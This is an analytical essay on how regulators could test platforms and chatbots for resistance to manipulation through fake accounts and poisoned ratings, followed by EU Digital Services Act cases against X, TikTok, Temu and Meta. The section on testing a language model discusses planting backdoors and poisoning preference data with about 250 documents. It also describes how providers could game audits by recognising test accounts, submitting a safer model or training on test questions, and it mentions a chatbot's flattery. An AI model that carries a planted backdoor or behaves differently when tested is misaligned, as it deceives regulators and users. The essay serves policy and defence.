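Suppose the law reads, "An actor controlling 1 percent of contributing accounts must not be able to change a published result by more than 0.1 points." A regulator tests a website with 99,000 real accounts, where guests rate hotels from 0 to 10. The regulator copies the site's ratings, adds 1,000 fake accounts to the copy (1 percent of the new total) and has them all rate the same hotel.

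If 20 guests have given that hotel an average of 4, a thousand scores of 10 raise the average to 9.9 and the median to 10. To hold the change to 0.1 points, a resilience bound would have to limit each account's influence to 0.0001 points, so the 20 honest guests together could move the score only 0.002 points from its default. No useful site could pass this test by changing its aggregation rule alone.

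The legislature could instead mean 1 percent of the accounts that rated each hotel. A hotel with 990 real ratings would then face ten fake ones. Any site that uses an average would pass without doing anything, because 1 percent of the ratings can't move an average by more than 0.1 on this scale. A site that uses the median might fail. If 496 guests gave the hotel 9 and 494 gave it 3, ten zeros would drop the median from 9 to 3. A hotel with 20 ratings would get no protection, since 1 percent of its raters is less than one account.

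A more workable standard might assume that the attacker controls ten accounts or 1 percent of the hotel's raters, whichever is greater, and limit the resulting change in the hotel's score to 0.5 points. A site that uses averages could comply by hiding a hotel's score until it had 190 ratings. That would hurt new hotels, so the legislature would have to weigh that harm against the protection.

The mandate would also have to specify whether "result" means a score or a rank. If 200 hotels have scores spread evenly between 7 and 9, neighbouring scores are about 0.01 points apart. Ten zeros among 1,000 ratings would lower an average of 8 by 0.08 points, but the hotel would fall about eight places.

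After that, the test is easy. For an average or a median, the regulator can calculate the worst possible attack, so a pass is conclusive. For a complicated rule like the one behind Community Notes, the regulator can only try the attacks it knows about. If a site also relies on catching fake accounts, a test on copied data would miss that protection. The regulator would have to open accounts on the live site, rate an invented hotel and see how many of those ratings the site kept.

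### Testing a language model

A chatbot answers an unlimited range of questions and may answer the same one differently each time, so the regulator has to measure something other than individual answers.

For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent to a hotel's score is the number a reward model assigns to an answer. The regulator could add fake comparisons to the data, retrain the reward model and measure how far the numbers moved. This would take fairly little compute, but it wouldn't show how much the finished chatbot's answers changed.

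A more direct test is to train the chatbot with and without the planted data and compare the answers. Hillel and colleagues did this with users' ratings and a small model. Retraining a large model from scratch would cost far too much, so the regulator would need a small copy. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about a ten-thousandth of the computation needed to train the larger Olmo 3. The finding that about 250 documents can plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes is some reason to trust small copies, at least for backdoors.

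Small effects would still be hard to detect. If planted data raised the rate of a false answer from 5 to 6 percent, the regulator would need about 8,000 answers from each model to have a good chance of noticing. It would also need more than one separately trained copy of each model, because two models trained on the same clean data can differ by chance.

The regulator could also test the live system with a harmless falsehood. It could use its own accounts to upvote answers that mention an invented animal, then ask the next version of the chatbot about that animal. This would test the provider's filters as well as its training, but a chatbot that ignored the animal might still learn from manipulated votes to favour a hotel chain. A simpler test would be to ask the same questions before and after every update. This might have caught ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025, but it couldn't show whether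 manipulators or the developer had caused a change.

Providers could game all of these tests:

- They could train the chatbot on the test questions, or teach it to say "people disagree" about every disputed subject, since an answer like that never moves.
- They could submit a safer model than the one the public uses.
- They could recognise the regulator's accounts and treat them differently, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to run cleaner during emissions tests.
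- They could count only their most trusted accounts as "contributing", which would leave the tester with a smaller 1 percent.

Fresh questions, ordinary-looking accounts and a minimum standard of usefulness would make cheating harder, but they wouldn't reveal a backdoor. A numerical limit therefore makes much more sense for the ratings used in preference tuning than for everything a chatbot says.

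### What a regulator would have to see

An inspector could easily check a design mandate on the hotel site by calculating the medians of the raw ratings and comparing them with the published scores. For a chatbot, the inspector would need the training code, the weight of every reward signal and some evidence that the released model came from that code. Getting that evidence might mean repeating the training.

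To enforce a process duty, a regulator mostly needs documents and the expertise to judge them. In its case about TikTok's addictive design, the European Commission examined the company's risk reports, internal data and replies to questions, reviewed the research and interviewed experts, according to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s addictive design in breach of Digital Services Act*.

| Form of law | What the regulator must see | What it can establish | An easy way to evade it |
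|---|---|---|---|
| Design mandate | Raw input, code and settings | Whether the provider used the required rule | Give the rule's result little weight |
| Performance standard | How results change when testers add input | Whether the attacks it tried exceeded the limit | Recognise the test |
| Process duty | Risk reports, internal documents and data | Whether the provider looked for risks and responded reasonably | Leave a system out of the report |

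X seems to have done what the last row describes. Vergnolle (2026) notes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and argues that they should have. A company that can leave a whole chatbot out of its reports can also leave out the ratings the chatbot learns from.

A duty to follow a process, such as assessing risk, can lead to a serious penalty even without a numerical limit. In May 2026 the European Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for poorly assessing the risk from illegal products. *The Commission takes the lead*, an overview by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, explains that Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service. Many of the chargers bought in test purchases failed basic safety tests, which supported the Commission's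 case. A regulator could similarly buy fake accounts to check a provider's claims about them.

### Proving that accounts work together

Punishing a real manipulator is harder than running a performance test, in which the regulator knows who controls the fake accounts because it created them. Democracy Reporting International's *Access or Exit Democracy?* (2025) describes 735 TikTok accounts that impersonated parties or candidates around five elections. TikTok removed 78.9 percent of them after the group reported them, but removing an account doesn't reveal who ran it. In Poland, researchers found 107 such accounts and couldn't establish their origin.

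A mandate should require less proof to discount ratings than to punish a person. A provider can compare devices, payments and timing without knowing anyone's name. Twenty accounts that rate the same five obscure hotels in one week are probably coordinated, but they might belong to a tour group, so their owners should have a chance to explain.

### Publishing a rule without helping attackers

People can't challenge an aggregation rule they haven't seen, but publishing it also informs attackers. The guarantees behind a median or a resilience bound hold even if attackers know the formula, so a provider can safely publish it. But software that detects fake accounts often stops working once attackers know which signals it uses. A law could require providers to publish the rule but let them show their detection methods only to the regulator.

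The regulator's own tests present a similar problem. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that the Commission keeps its methods for testing TikTok secret so that platforms can't game them. But secrecy can weaken a case in court. Brandstätter and Hirst (2026) report in *X challenges EU's evidence handling in Digital Services Act court appeal* that X is arguing the Commission's conditions for seeing evidence made it hard to prepare a defence.

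A regulator could keep its test questions secret until the test was over, then give them to the provider and never reuse them. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the questions beforehand, which is a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The provider could later use it to confirm that the regulator hadn't chosen the questions after seeing the answers.

### Training data, logs and downloadable models

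To investigate a real attack, a regulator needs records showing which accounts submitted which ratings and which model was trained on them. Providers may have deleted these records, or may refuse to share them because they contain personal data and trade secrets. A legislature could require providers to keep the records for a fixed period and let inspectors examine them on site.

Regulators could not rely on providers' own reports alone. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to explain their moderation decisions in a public database. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) analysed 1.58 billion of these explanations, and notes that earlier studies found problems with companies' compliance and the database's structure that limit its reliability. A law on AI systems trained on public input would need to specify precisely what providers must record and require someone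 to check samples of those records.

Models that people can download are easier to test, since a regulator can question its own copy as often as it likes without the developer noticing. But they are harder to correct, because the developer can't recall the copies and other companies may train them further on ratings the developer never sees. It is sensible to hold the developer responsible for public input used before release, and to hold any company that later retrains the model and offers it to the public responsible for what it adds. Where a developer also publishes the training data, as with Olmo 3, outsiders can check much of this themselves.

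### Small providers and regulators' skills

A percentage limit protects small sites least. At $3 an account, controlling 1 percent of accounts costs $30,000 on a site with a million accounts but $6 on a forum with 200. Requiring every site to withstand a $30,000 attack would remove the difference, but the forum couldn't comply.

If the law exempts small services altogether, manipulators can move to them. *Regulatory Challenges & Gaps in Addressing Systemic Platform Abuse*, a report by Sessa, Miguel Serrano and McNamee for the research group EU DisinfoLab, found that campaigns repeatedly used Telegram and other platforms too small for the strictest duties in the EU's Digital Services Act. A better compromise would be to have the regulator supply free testing software and to base legal duties on what a system decides, since a small city's consultation on closing a road may need more protection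 than a large hobby forum.

Regulators also need people who can run these tests. Bologa says in *Disinformation Dilemma* that national agencies lack advanced digital forensics, and proposes a shared enforcement fund. The best use of such a fund seems to be a shared laboratory, so that 27 countries don't each have to develop their own methods for testing whether a chatbot can be poisoned. Even the Commission spent two and a half years developing its tools for investigating TikTok.

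### What X's fine was for

The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later, the first fine under the DSA. Loyens & Loeff list three reasons for the fine: X let anyone obtain a blue checkmark without verification, its advertising archive wasn't transparent enough, and it gave researchers too little access to public data.

The checkmark is somewhat relevant to fake accounts, since it looked like proof of identity and wasn't. But the fine wasn't about how X's algorithms combine people's input. It also didn't settle the part of the Commission's case about information manipulation on X, which was still open when the Commission announced its preliminary findings on the other issues in July 2024, according to Slaughter and May's *European Commission finds X in breach of the DSA*.

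On February 16, 2026, X's companies and Elon Musk filed three cases against the decision, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. In one of them, X.AI Holdings denies that it is the "provider" of X. It also argues that the Commission relied on undisclosed evidence and did not consider how new the alleged offence was when setting the fine. EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) summarises all eight arguments. The cases were still pending in late September, when the US Justice Department applied to support X. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the Commission said it would defend the fine.

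In July the Commission accepted X's plan for advertising and researchers' access, although the Board for Digital Services had found it inadequate overall, according to MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026). X must carry out the plan within six months, and an independent auditor will check the results. By then the whole process will have taken about three years, even though it is much easier to tell whether researchers can get data than whether an algorithm resists manipulation.

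### TikTok and Romania's election

The case closest to this subject has moved even more slowly. Shortly after the first round of Romania's 2024 presidential election, the authorities sent the Commission classified documents about bot-amplified disinformation on TikTok. The Commission asked TikTok for information and opened formal proceedings in December 2024. On October 8, 2026, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission was still requesting a considerable amount of evidence (Agerpres, *TikTok riscă amenzi de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri*, 2026).

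By then, 17 months had passed since Romania repeated the election. TikTok has said that it found and removed six covert networks aimed at Romanians in 2024. The Commission has to decide whether the company did enough, which is harder than showing that bots existed. Regnier said that evidence now comes from other European elections too. This could help establish a pattern, but it also gives the Commission a reason to keep investigating after every election.

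The EU DisinfoLab report suggests that manipulation often continues after researchers expose it. Sessa and colleagues reviewed 12 incidents around elections in Germany, Poland, Moldova and the Czech Republic, and found that well-known campaigns kept returning. In Poland, researchers reported 279 posts on X that they linked to the Russian operation Doppelgänger, and X replied that the posts broke no rules. Meta did better, removing 221 of 316 fraudulent Czech advertisements.

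The team chose three incidents from each country and relied on other groups' descriptions, so the report can't show how common such failures are. Moldova isn't in the EU, and in half the cases the researchers hadn't formally reported the material, which gives the platforms a partial excuse. The report is more useful in showing that outsiders usually couldn't tell whether an algorithm had recommended a post or users had found it themselves. Without that information, nobody can show that fake accounts misled the algorithm as well as people. The possible exception was a network of 146 Czech TikTok accounts, mostly bots, whose posts reportedly spread through the "For You" feed.

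### Whether regulators can assess an algorithm's design

On November 6, 2026, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's "For You" feed breaks the DSA by drawing users into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, self-harm and body image. Officials told reporters that they had obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They concluded that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. One official said they "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm" (Martin).

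This is good evidence that a regulator can assess an algorithm by what it does, although TikTok can still contest the finding. But a rabbit hole is easier to detect than manipulation. To look for a rabbit hole, the regulator can play sad videos on a single test account and record what the feed shows next. To test for manipulation, it would need many accounts and would have to measure what they changed for other people, who might be real users if the service is live.

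The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want and less on how long they watch. Fake accounts would have less influence if each person's statements affected only that person's feed. If TikTok combined everyone's statements, fake accounts could submit statements too, so the Commission would have to test separately whether the remedy could be manipulated.

The investigation has also led to something like a design mandate. In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms from choosing what children see based solely on engagement signals. Officials said their work on TikTok directly inspired this provision. A process duty can therefore help a regulator learn enough to propose a narrow design rule.

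The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (December 3, 2026) states that Meta failed to introduce or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that post large numbers of scam advertisements. The risk stayed largely the same through Meta's first four annual reports on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission reached this preliminary view without a numerical limit, partly from complaints that national regulators had passed on. It would probably receive far fewer complaints about a manipulated chatbot.
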